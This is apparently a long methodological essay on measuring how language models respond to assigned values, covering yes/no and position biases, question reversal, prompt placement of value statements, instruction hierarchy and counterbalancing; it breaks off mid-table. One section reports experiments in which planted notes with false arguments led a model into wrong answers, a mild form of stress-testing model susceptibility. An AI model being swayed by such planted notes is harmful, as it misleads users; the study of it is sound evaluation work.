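
Bhatt and Ivanova found that the direction of a yes/no bias can change even within a model. They tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two sets of simple factual questions with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers. Without examples in the prompt, all four families leaned towards "yes" on one set, and three leaned towards "no" on the other. Adding two worked examples reversed the lean in some cases. They take this as evidence that the human bias towards "yes" is mainly social, because models that learn from word patterns don't reproduce it.

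Researchers could remove most of the bias by estimating it on part of a question set with balanced correct answers and subtracting it from the rest. A value test has no correct answers to balance, but asking every item in both directions serves a similar purpose, because a consistent model would then answer "yes" half the time.

The wording used to reverse a question can also affect the answer. Hasan and colleagues compared questions negated with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?") and questions negated with the separate word "not" ("Is it not correct that...?"). The correct answer was the same, but average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. A question that begins "Is it not correct" can sound like a request for agreement, and the model may have read it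 that way. For the laptop item, "Should the office replace" is therefore a safer reversal than "Should the office not keep".

### Splitting a "yes" into word and position

If reversing a question changes a model's answers, the model may be responding to what "yes" affirms, to the word "yes" itself, or to where that word appears in the instruction. Huang designed a set of crossed forms to separate these possibilities.

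The basic unit is a flip pair, meaning two forms that pose the same decision and differ in one feature. On the laptop item, the keep and replace questions make such a pair. Let p₊ be the probability of the thrifty answer when that answer is "yes", and p₋ its probability when it is "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

measures the stance, and

b = p₊ − p₋

measures the pull. If the model gives the thrifty answer 80% of the time on the keep form and 50% on the replace form, z is 0.3 and b is also 0.3. In the additive model's terms, the stance S is (1 + z)/2, or 65%, and the word pull W is b/2, or 15 percentage points.

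Researchers comparing the two forms of a question have to match answers by meaning, not by label. Subtracting the "yes" rate on one form from the "yes" rate on the other would mix the model's opinion into the measured pull. Braun's baseline for the "disagree" question had a similar problem.

Huang then crossed the direction of the question with the printed order of "yes" and "no", which gives the same four forms as the additive model. Let d₁ be the value of b when "yes" is printed first and d₂ its value when "no" is printed first. The position component is (d₁ − d₂)/2 and the word component is (d₁ + d₂)/2. A tester who reverses the question but always prints "yes" first can measure only their sum, d₁.

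In each of the 20 dilemmas, someone could break a moral rule for the greater good, and the questions took the form "Do you approve" or "Do you oppose". The main analysis used 18, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning. All but the two Gemini models ran without a system message, and no prompt in the main analysis assigned a value, so the results describe tendencies that exist before a compliance test adds anything.

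Every configuration had at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero. With so many comparisons, some intervals would exclude zero by chance, but 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one that did after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off showed the largest pull. With "yes" printed first, its b averaged −0.91, meaning it answered "yes" only about 5% of the time across the "approve" and "oppose" questions. Taken at face value, these answers mean that it rarely approved of or opposed anything. The word component, a pull towards "no", was −0.70, and the position component, a pull towards whichever word came last, was −0.21. With "no" printed first, the position component favoured "yes" and partly offset the word component, so b shrank to −0.48. The exact sizes are uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of four matching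 answers were complete and readable.

GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost unbiased with reasoning turned off. Its b was −0.08, and the interval included zero.

### Using letters to isolate the verdict

To separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, Huang used neutral letters and stated in each question which letter meant yes. Combining two directions of the question, two meanings of the letters and two printed orders gives eight forms. For the laptop item, the forms would be as follows, where L and P are the letter and position pulls, as before, and V is a pull towards affirming the question's proposition, whatever it is.

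| Question | Key, in printed order | Thrifty answer | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep? | A = yes, B = no | A, first | S + V + L + P |
| Keep? | B = no, A = yes | A, second | S + V + L − P |
| Keep? | B = yes, A = no | B, first | S + V − L + P |
| Keep? | A = no, B = yes | B, second | S + V − L − P |
| Replace? | A = yes, B = no | B, second | S − V − L − P |
| Replace? | B = no, A = yes | B, first | S − V − L + P |
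| Replace? | B = yes, A = no | A, second | S − V + L − P |
| Replace? | A = no, B = yes | A, first | S − V + L + P |

V is half the gap between the average of the four keep forms and the average of the four replace forms. Huang calls this verdict attachment, and it can be negative if a model prefers to reject. A tester who asked only the keep question would get S + V, even if they balanced the letters and positions, while averaging all eight forms leaves S.

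For Sonnet 4.5, verdict attachment was close to zero, at +0.04, although missing answers left only 11 dilemmas for this estimate. The model's tendency to reject both "approve" and "oppose" disappeared when it no longer had to answer "yes" or "no", so those words were apparently the main problem.

Luna had the largest verdict attachment, +0.42, with an interval from +0.27 to +0.58. The attachment was positive with all five sets of labels that Huang crossed in full, at each of three reasoning levels, and ranged from +0.16 to +0.42. In the table's units, +0.42 is a V of 21 percentage points. If V were the same for the laptop item, a model with no preference about laptops would appear to comply with thrift 71% of the time on the keep question, even with balanced letters.

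It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with Luna's results on ordinary yes/no questions, where the word component should already include any preference for affirming but was only −0.03. The attachment may depend on the format and appear mainly when the model has to translate its verdict into a stated code. This seems more likely than an aversion to the word "yes" of about −0.45 that happens to cancel the attachment, because Luna showed almost no pull between the Chinese words for yes and no when Huang used them as labels, and it favoured "I do" over "I do not" by +0.29. If the attachment does depend on the format, a tester can't measure the pull with letters and then use it to correct answers given as words.

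### When a small pull only means saturation

The S-shaped curve described earlier shows that pulls are easiest to see when a model is undecided. Huang calls the curve's two parameters susceptibility (m, the strength of the pull) and decisiveness (s, how gradually the answers change). A small s means an abrupt change. Huang estimated each model's stance θ on each dilemma from its numerical ratings, so θ didn't depend on the yes/no answers being explained.

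Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models with flat results mentioned earlier, had an average word component of only −0.06. But on the fitted curve (m = −0.058, s = 0.049), the difference between the two forms would be −0.53 at an exact tie and practically zero at θ = 0.5. The fit is uncertain because few of the model's dilemmas were close to a tie. Even for GPT-5.4-mini, the other model, the interval for m ran from −0.12 to +0.09, which doesn't rule out a moderate pull.

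Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning also had small pulls, but its s was only 0.03, so a shift in stance would affect its answers only very near a tie. Huang considers the model's susceptibility unresolved.

Decisiveness is different from temperature. All the calls ran at temperature 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across the fits.

In a compliance test, the assigned value can move a model towards a tie between the options. Suppose a model firmly prefers to keep working laptops. Without a value statement, it will favour keeping them whether the question asks about keeping or replacing them, and the tester may conclude that the question's direction doesn't matter. Assigning convenience as the value could then leave the model undecided, and the direction would strongly affect its answer. A tester who checked for pulls only in the run without the value would miss this.

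Huang also checked whether the fitted curve could predict results on ten new dilemmas for Claude Haiku 4.5. The curve predicted an average word component of −0.44, and the result was −0.49. For position, it predicted −0.37, and the result was −0.32. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position, and reusing the old average would have worked better for position. The curve helps explain why an average is small, but it isn't accurate enough to correct the result of a single item.

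### What reasoning changed

Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and testers can request more or less of it, but they don't always get the amount they request. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens. A comparison of "low reasoning" with "no reasoning" may therefore compare two nearly identical conditions, and testers should report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

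When models reasoned at length, the largest pulls shrank. Sonnet 4.5's apparent pull fell from −0.91 to −0.22, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position component from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word component roughly unchanged. Reasoning introduced a pull in GPT-5.4-mini, whose apparent pull was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with a little and +0.11 with a lot.

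Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 across the three levels, but its apparent pull stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A tester who only reversed the question would therefore have missed the improvement.

Some of the reduction may also come from models becoming more decisive. With reasoning, Haiku's m for the word component fell by 59%, but s fell by a similar proportion. Since the pull at an exact tie depends on m divided by s, Haiku would be about as easy to sway at a tie as before, but undecided over a narrower range. The fit with reasoning is less reliable because many answers were close to 0% or 100%.

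### When two questions are not true opposites

All these calculations assume that "yes" to one question means the same as "no" to the other. The laptop item doesn't quite meet this condition. An office could stop using old laptops without replacing them, perhaps because the staff have desktop computers. It could also replace them and keep the old ones as spares. Someone could therefore sensibly answer "no" to both questions, or "yes" to both.

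Suppose a model has no pull towards any word or position. It favours keeping the laptops 50% of the time, replacing them 20% of the time, and getting rid of them without buying new ones 30% of the time. It therefore gives the supposedly thrifty answer 50% of the time on the keep form and 80% on the replace form. The calculation then gives a stance of 65% and a word pull of −15 points, although the model has no word pull and favours keeping the laptops only half the time. Neutral letters don't solve the problem, because a model that favours neither course will still choose the letter for "no" on both questions, which will look like negative verdict attachment.

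Letter labels help rule out neutrality as an explanation in some cases. If Sonnet 4.5 had rejected both "approve" and "oppose" because it was neutral, it should also have rejected both when the answers were labelled with letters, but on average it didn't. Huang also found that models nearly always committed to one course when they answered in free text. But Huang acknowledges that forced yes/no answers can't fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency or from an unexpected reading of the question.

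The choice of opposites also affected the size of the pulls. In a follow-up with three of the configurations, Huang replaced the "approve" and "oppose" pair with two full questions, each proposing one of the two courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word component went from almost zero to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's word component grew from −0.70 to −0.85. "Keep" and "replace" are more like these full questions than like "approve" and "oppose", so Luna's +0.42 is a poor predictor of its result on the laptop item.

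An easy way to improve the laptop item is to state in both versions that the office will either keep using the laptops or replace them with new ones. This rules out other possibilities, but it also makes the prompt longer and could change how the model interprets the choice.

Other topics are harder to reverse. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested whether reverse-coding would make models less likely to choose socially acceptable answers. Reverse-coding is the survey term for turning a question around and then converting the answers back. They gave three models the demographic profiles of simulated Americans and compared the models' answers with those of 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey.

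They judged only six of their ten questions suitable for reversal, and the results were mixed. On climate change, reversal brought both Llama models closer to the human answers. The original question asked how much climate change was affecting the weather, and the reversed one asked how much the respondent agreed that the two were unrelated. The rewording changed the type of question as well as its direction, so it isn't clear which change helped.

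On gender roles, all three models moved further from the human answers. The original described a man working outside the home while a woman looks after the home and family, and the reversed version described the two sharing both kinds of work. Someone who thinks either arrangement is fine would give the same answer to both versions, so converting the answers back makes little sense. Chapala and colleagues attribute the worse match to this change in meaning.

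Their comparison is also limited because the human respondents had answered only the original questions. People might also have answered the reversed ones differently, as they did with "forbid" and "allow". A poor match after reversal could therefore come from the model, from the new wording, or from an effect that people share. For a compliance test, comparing the model's own answers to both versions is more informative, provided researchers first check that nobody could sensibly give the same answer to both.

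## Where the assigned value stands in the prompt

A tester who has balanced the options, the labels and the direction of the laptop question must still decide where to put the sentence "You value thrift above convenience". It can go in the system message, or before or after the question in the user message. This choice can change how often a model gives the thrifty answer. Part of the change may be legitimate, because developers train models to give the system message more authority, but part can come from position alone.

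### Separating the channel from the position

To find out whether a value affects a model's answers more when it comes from the system message, a tester might run the test once with the value there and once with it in the user message. This changes both the channel, meaning the type of message that carries the value, and the prompt position, meaning the value's place relative to the question. The system message comes before the question, while a note in the user message usually goes after the answer options.

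Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, identified this problem in earlier studies of misleading advice and separated the two factors by putting the same text in one of three slots. This is how the design would look for the laptop item, with made-up compliance rates:

| Slot for the value statement | Channel | Position | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | System | Before the question | 70% |
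| Top of the user message | User | Before the question | 66% |
| Between the options and the answer instruction | User | After the options | 84% |

Moving the value from the system message to the top of the user message lowered compliance from 70% to 66%. Moving it from there to after the question and options raised compliance to 84%. A tester who left out the top of the user message would see only the rise from 70% to 84%, and might wrongly conclude that the model gives more weight to users.

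### A bare note and an argument

Ni tried the design on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, with 300 multiple-choice exam questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. Each prompt included a note recommending the wrong answer the model was most inclined to choose. Some notes only stated the answer, such as "Note from the session organiser: The answer is B." Others added a persuasive but false argument. The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before it answered.

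Without a note, the model got 0.9% of the questions wrong. With one, nearly all its errors were the recommended answer, so the error rate shows how often it followed the note. These rates are averages over two speakers, the organiser and another participant, and over confident and hesitant wording:

| Slot for the note | Bare note | Note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 10.9% | 61.6% |
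| Top of the user message | 14.3% | 67.2% |
| After the options | 21.7% | 40.4% |

The bare note had the most effect when it came after the options, while the note with an argument had the most effect when it came before the question. Putting the note in the system message or the user message made much less difference. At the same position, the system message was less effective than the user message by 3.4 percentage points for the bare note and 5.6 for the note with an argument.

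The result for arguments is more robust than the result for bare notes. When Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt, the error rates for the argument were 59.2%, 61.5% and 37.4%, in the same order as in the table. For the bare note they were 13.2%, 12.5% and 15.0%, so the late position lost most of its advantage. Another version of the prompt, which used only bare notes, produced too many unfinished answers to determine the direction of the effect.

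The size of the effect also depended on who wrote the note and how confident it sounded. Moving the organiser's confident bare note from the system message to the end raised errors from 19.9% to 49.9%. Moving another participant's hesitant note the same way raised errors only from 5.0% to 6.6%.

### Why an argument may need to come first

A likely reason the value statement has more influence when it comes before the options is that most language models process each token using only the text before it. If the statement comes after the options, the model has already processed "keep" and "replace" without it. The model can still combine the value with the options when it produces the answer, but it has less computation left to do so.

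Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested this explanation on 21 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. Their average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options and 54.5% when it came after them, which was hardly better than their accuracy without the passage. Older models that process text in both directions showed almost no gap.

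They also blocked the options' access to an earlier passage, which reduced accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. When the passage came last, they recovered 8.2 points of the 14.7-point gap by printing the options again after it. Telling the models to reason step by step roughly halved the gap, presumably because the reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. A test that requires a one-word answer may therefore be more sensitive to prompt position than one that allows reasoning.

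This explanation fits Ni's findings, though that study didn't test it. An argument for an option only makes sense in relation to that option, but "The answer is B" needs no comparison and might have more influence when it appears late in the prompt.

Ok and Lee measured a gap of 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and more than 20 points on the two with longer ones, so a single sentence about thrift might produce only a small effect. The gap also depended on the letter of the correct answer, falling from 22.4 points for A to 9.9 for D, the option closest to a passage placed after the options. Option order and prompt position can therefore interact, so a tester should balance the order of the options separately for each prompt position.

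### From advice to values

The effect sizes Ni reported are unlikely to carry over to value statements. The notes conflicted with correct answers that the model could already give, but an instruction to be thrifty creates no comparable conflict. The model also made almost no errors at the start, whereas a value test might start near a tie, where the same influence has more effect.

It is also hard to predict whether a bare value statement has more effect early or late in the prompt. "You value thrift above convenience" is as short as Ni's bare note, but it doesn't name an answer. The model has to infer that keeping the laptops is the thrifty choice, which makes the statement more like an argument and favours an early position. But this inference is very easy, so the benefit of recency could still outweigh that of an early position.

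The predictions are clearer for other statements. If the prompt explains the value, for instance by adding that money spent on new equipment isn't available for anything else, the model has more material to relate to the options, and an early position should help. A prompt that says "You value thrift, so answer 'yes'" is more like Ni's bare note, so a late position might help. These predictions are tentative because Ni tested only one model and knew of no earlier study that separated channel from position while keeping the text fixed.

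A tester could check this explanation by repeating the options after a value statement that comes late in the prompt. If compliance then moves towards the rate for the early position, the difference between positions probably arose partly because the model had processed the options without access to the value.

Position may affect comparisons between bare and explained values, even in tests that aren't about position. In Ni's main experiment, adding the argument raised errors by about 51 points in the system message, 53 at the top of the user message and 19 after the options. If explanations of values behaved similarly, one tester could report that explaining a value helps a lot and another that it helps modestly, only because they used different parts of the prompt.

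The value's place relative to the model's own earlier answers can matter too. In a further experiment, Ni used questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. After a bare misleading note, 27.6% of initially correct answers became wrong when the prompt didn't show the earlier answer, compared with 1.9% when it included the model's earlier reasoning and answer. The same reasoning gave almost as much protection when it was attributed to another participant, so the effect didn't depend on presenting the answer as the model's own.

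The earlier answer also made the model harder to correct. A bare note with the right answer fixed 80.2% of wrong answers when the earlier answer was absent and 23.3% when it was present. Suppose a tester asks about the laptops without assigning a value, then adds "You value thrift above convenience" and asks again in the same conversation. If the model answers "replace" both times, the tester may conclude that it ignores the value, when it might have followed it in a fresh conversation.

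### Rules and reminders

The effect of the channel is less clear in research on ordinary instructions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules at once for writing a short essay, such as required words and an exact number of paragraphs, and checked compliance automatically. Eliav put the same block of rules either in the system message or at the top of the user message, before the essay task. This comparison changes the channel while keeping the position nearly the same, although the system message was empty when the rules were in the user message.

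When 160 rules were moved to the user message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The 1.8-point drop may be less certain than it seems, because many of the rule checks came from the same essays.

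A prompt with 160 rules is very different from one with a single value, and no model followed all 160 rules even once. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to the laptop test. But the results show that the channel can have opposite effects on different models, including two from the same family. A ranking of models by compliance could therefore change if the tester moved the value from one channel to the other.

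*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared places to put a reminder in decisions more like the laptop item. Five open-weight models made 24 everyday organisational choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action, such as whether to try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. In some runs, the models first saw a report of failures at other organisations. The report wasn't about the decision at hand, but it made the models choose the less cautious action 14.1 percentage points less often.

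The researchers then added the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically." The report's effect shrank to 10.9 points when this reminder was in the system message (or the equivalent developer message), and to 6.8 points when it was at the start of the user message containing the task. These reductions aren't firmly established, as each had a corrected p-value of about 0.067. The two placements also differed in order as well as channel, because the report came after the reminder in the system message but before the one in the user message.

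The runs without a report are more informative about the channel because the reminder came shortly before the task in both placements. Although the reminder had no external information to apply to, it reduced the share of less cautious choices from 42.7% to 38.1% when placed in the system message and to 30.4% when placed in the user message. The difference of almost 8 points between the placements is in the same direction as the channel effects in Ni's experiment, but larger.

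When the reminder was in the user message, the share of less cautious choices fell by about 12 percentage points without the report but by only about 5 with it. The gap between the two conditions shrank mainly because the models became more cautious when there was no report to resist. Looking only at the gap would therefore overstate how much the reminder improved the models' use of information.

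A tester who moves the value statement should keep every other instruction in place. When Zheng and colleagues moved only the answer-with-a-letter instruction from the question to the system or developer message, the effect of the negative report fell by about 7.5 points.

An average can stay the same while individual answers change. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same worked examples at the start or end of the system prompt or the user message. Across ten open-weight models, moving the examples from the start to the end of the user message changed more than 30% of predictions in question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. The best position varied with the task and the model. Likewise, moving the assigned value in a value test with many items could leave the compliance rate unchanged but change which items the model complies on.

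### Repeating the statement

Since no slot is best for every model, a tester might put the value in several slots at once. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, tested this with a procedural instruction that told seven models to work through a medical question under eight headings and not to choose an answer before the third. The instruction was tested in every combination of three places: the system message, before the question and after the question. With 300 questions, this made 16,800 runs.

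A single copy of the instruction gave most of the benefit. Responses passed all eight automatic checks 88.8% of the time with the instruction in the system message, 92.6% with it before the question and 89.3% with it after the question. Moving it from the system message to just before the question, which mainly changes the channel, made about as much difference as moving it from before the question to after, which changes the position. Ni's finding that position matters far more than channel may therefore not apply to instructions of this kind.

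On average, the pass rate rose from 90.2% with one copy to 93.2% with two. Adding a copy after the question helped most, and the best combination, a copy in the system message and another at the end, reached 94.5%. But adding a copy in the system message when there was already one before the question lowered the rate slightly, from 92.6% to 91.5%. Using all three places gave 93.2%. The share of responses that committed to an answer too early rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three.

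Repeating the instruction had no overall effect on accuracy, which was 60.21% with either one copy or two. In a blind check of 30 cases where the automatic tests of format favoured the repeated instruction, a human judge saw no difference in 20 and agreed with the tests in the other 10. A value test measures compliance by the answer, so these gains in format may not raise it.

To average out the effect of position, the tester should state the value in only one slot per call and use each slot equally often. Stating it three times in one prompt does not do this, because it gives the model a stronger and more unusual instruction than stating it once in any slot.

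### Values that always stand in the same place

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the prompts for simulated European Social Survey respondents gave ten facts about each respondent, then 21 personal values, always directly before the question. The values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and about seven-tenths of GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third for the real respondents. The values' fixed position can complicate the interpretation of this otherwise careful result.

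This might mean that models rely on stated values more than people's actual answers warrant, or that they give extra weight to whatever comes just before the question. The large number of values can't explain the difference from people, because the researchers used the same attributes to predict the human answers. Position is unlikely to explain everything either, since the attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. But the researchers never moved the values, so the size of any position effect is unknown. Putting the values first in half the prompts would have measured it.

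There is evidence that the order of characteristics within a persona can affect a model's answers. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 respondents to the US General Social Survey from six characteristics. On a question about confidence in federal vaccine oversight, moving party identification from last to first raised agreement with the real answers by 0.16 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the change was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

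This result doesn't settle which place in the prompt has the most influence, because agreement can improve either when a model uses a characteristic more or when it stops relying on it too heavily. If agreement improved because the models used party identification more, then the first place had more influence than the last in two of the three models, which would be the opposite of the effect suspected in the European study.

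Putting the assigned values in a separate message doesn't necessarily change their position relative to the question. Abels and colleagues put their value personas at the end of the system message and started the user message with the survey question, so the values still came directly before the question. Comparing such a study with one that puts everything in the user message doesn't show what would happen if the values came after the options.

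### When the system message should count for more

A difference between channels may be intended rather than an artefact. OpenAI's Chain of Command gives each instruction an authority level, and the model should prioritise "higher-authority instructions when conflicts arise". Models learn these levels from the role labels on messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual ranking as system, then user, then the output of tools such as web search.

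This ranking applies when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary instruction following, which is whether a model does what an instruction asks. If the system message assigns thrift and the user asks for the most convenient option whatever the cost, a model that favours thrift may be doing what its developer intended. The usual laptop test has no such conflict. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey both developers and users except in certain categories that require a refusal or a safer answer, so "You value thrift above convenience" should have much the same effect in the system message or the user message when nothing contradicts it.

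A model could reasonably treat the statement as a standing policy when it comes from the developer and as a request to play a part when it comes from the user. If compliance differs slightly between the end of the system message and the top of the user message, it is therefore hard to tell whether the difference is legitimate or a presentation artefact. The case is clearer when the statement moves from before the question to after the options within the user message, because the speaker and the request stay the same. A change in compliance is then a presentation artefact.

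To test whether a model follows the system message because of its authority, the tester has to create a conflict and control for order. Suppose the system message assigns thrift, the top of the user message assigns convenience, and the model follows the system message's value in 80% of answers, averaged over runs with the two values swapped. This could be because of the system message's authority or because it comes first. To separate the two, the tester can put both statements in the user message, one after the other, and again average over runs with the values swapped. If the model follows the earlier value 45% of the time, being first doesn't explain the preference, and placing a value in the system message adds about 35 percentage points. If it follows the earlier value 78% of the time, that placement adds almost nothing.

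A weak result in this test wouldn't show that the model ignores assigned values. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, IHEval, in which models performed much worse when instructions conflicted, and telling them the order of priority helped little. A model might reliably follow thrift when it is the only value in the prompt, but fail to give the system message priority when the user assigns the opposite value.

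## Counterbalancing, randomisation and what they can hide

A tester can seldom stop a model from favouring a word, a letter or a place in a list, but can choose question forms so that these pulls cancel when the results are averaged. This doesn't have to take more calls. Suppose the tester has 80 calls for the laptop item, and the model has a stance (S) of 60%, a pull towards "yes" (W) of 10 percentage points and a pull towards the first answer (P) of 15. If the pulls add, the keep question gives a compliance rate of 85% with "yes" first and 55% with "no" first, and the replace question gives 35% and 65% for the same two orders.

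### Four ways to spend 80 calls

| Scheme | Calls | Expected rate | Pulls that cancel | Pulls the tester can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed form | 80 on "keep", "yes" first | 85% | None | None |
| Random order | 80 on "keep", with a new random order each time | 70% | P, roughly | P |
| Exact counterbalancing | 40 on "keep" in each order | 70% | P | P |
| Full crossing | 20 on each of the four forms | 60% | P and W | P and W |

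With one fixed form, nothing in the answers hints that 85% is 25 points above the stance, however many calls the tester makes.

Randomising the order removes most of P, but it rarely splits 80 calls exactly in half. A split of 46 to 34 is ordinary and would turn the expected 70% into 72%. The tester can correct for this by calculating the rate for each order and averaging the two, provided the software saved the order used in each call. Exact counterbalancing avoids the problem. Neither method removes W, because "yes" is the thrifty answer in all 80 calls.

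Full crossing removes both pulls, and the average is still about as precise. The standard errors of the average, W and P are all about 5 points, since every call contributes to all three estimates. The rates for single forms are less precise, with standard errors of 8 to 11 points. Crossing doesn't reveal the effect of anything the tester never varied, such as the position of the value statement. It also can't separate a pull towards the word "yes" from verdict attachment without the neutral letters described earlier.

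Some direct evidence suggests that balancing is a better use of calls than repetition. Didenko and colleagues describe a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as a judge. Its agreement rate was 60.9% with six repeated samples and 62.5% when the same budget also covered swapped positions. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains are small, but they required no extra calls. Didenko and colleagues also cite a separate analysis in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

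Items with more than two options need a method for choosing which orders to run, because even five options have 120 possible orders. Rotating the list takes only five runs and puts every option in every place once. But each option usually keeps the same neighbour, which matters if the model compares adjacent options. A Williams Latin square also balances which option comes directly before which. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used one to present ten therapeutic frameworks in ten of more than 3.6 million possible orders. Rating scales are harder to balance. Shuffling them would look strange, and reversing them leaves the middle option where it was, so reversal can't correct for a pull towards the middle place.

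### Reporting each form beside the average

Two models can both average 60% across four forms, one by scoring 60% on every form and the other with scores that range from 35% to 85%. People who use the models see one form at a time, so they would find the second much less dependable.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* shows how averaging across response orders can hide an order effect. The researchers reversed the response scale for half their samples and converted the answers back, which is sound practice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted liberal persona averaged 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed one, while the conservative persona averaged 0.44 and 0.27. The combined averages, 0.37 and about 0.36, don't reveal that each persona's score fell by around 0.2 when the order was reversed. They also hide a change in which persona scored higher, from the liberal one in the original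 order to the conservative one in the reversed order. These figures cover many questions, so differences between the personas on individual questions may have partly cancelled.

Order and label biases can also depend on each other. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items was closer to a third. They crossed five features of the prompt, which made 32 forms. GPT-4 chose the first option 54% of the time when the sets were labelled with letters and 73% of the time when they were labelled with symbols such as % and *. Replacing the letters weakened the label bias but strengthened the order bias. On the worst form, where the first option was labelled B, GPT-4 chose it 91.67% of the time.

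Telling the model that the order and labels were random didn't help, but averaging over every combination of order and labels eliminated both biases. Although GPT-4 is now an old model, interactions like these are a reason to test every combination. A tester who measures the effect of the letters in one order and the effect of position with one set of labels can't safely add the two effects.

With four or eight forms, a small table of rates is enough. For larger designs, *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh) adapts specification curve analysis, which reports the results of all defensible choices instead of just one. The paper applies it to 2,592 combinations of choices across six models.

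### The model that always answers B

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey. When they averaged over the possible answer orders, the models without instruction training chose all the options about equally often, whatever the question. A model that picks a letter without regard to what it stands for would produce the same average, so the result doesn't show that these models had no leaning.

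Suppose a model gets "A. Keep them, B. Replace them" in 20 calls and "A. Replace them, B. Keep them" in another 20, and always answers B. It complies with thrift 0% of the time in the first order and 100% in the second, so its balanced rate is 50%. A model that chose each action about half the time in both orders would have about the same average.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call this behaviour position lock, which covers a preference for either a letter or its place. They gave nine models from five companies 18 dilemmas in Korean, with no right answers and no assigned values. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times.

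They summarised each model with a concentration index, which is the average over all items of

2 × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of answers that chose one particular option, whichever letter it had. The index is 1 if a model always makes the same choice on each item and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. Researchers may read a low value as a sign of neutrality. The lock fraction is the share of items on which the model's most common letter is the same in both orders.

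GPT-5.5 had an index of 0.95 and no locked items. Opus 4.8 had an index of 0.34 and 11 locked items, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an index of 0.06 and all 18 items locked. Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the lock fraction was −0.986.

This correlation is largely built in, as Won and colleagues acknowledge. A fully locked item has a p of 0.5 and adds nothing to the index, so the index can't be much higher than the share of unlocked items. For Opus, that ceiling is 7/18, or 0.39. Models with strong preferences on their unlocked items all fall near their ceilings, which puts them close to a straight line. Looking at the unlocked items directly is more informative. Opus had an index of 0.62 on its seven, so it was moderately committed where it responded to the content. Its locked items had an index of 0.17 instead of zero, because an item counts as locked even if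 the content changes some of the answers.

The lock fraction also has to be compared with chance, because even an indifferent model will sometimes favour the same letter in both orders. With 20 answers per order, A wins 41.2% of the time, B wins 41.2%, and the rest are ties. The probability that the same letter wins both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so chance alone would lock about six items out of 18. Opus's 11 locked items are unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.017), but Claude Sonnet 5's nine could be (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues leave Sonnet's status undetermined.

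Collecting more answers would raise this chance floor towards 0.5, because ties would become rarer. Counting the A and B answers to each item works better, because an indifferent model splits its 40 answers roughly evenly between the two letters, while a locked one gives the same letter nearly every time.

### Access and reasoning settings

The low readings came from particular ways of accessing the models. Won and colleagues tested the Claude models first through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, then through the API, which takes requests directly from code, and finally through the API with reasoning allowed at maximum effort. DeepSeek's first reading came through a different client with a limited token budget, and its API returned empty answers without reasoning.

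| Model | Measure | Client program | API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
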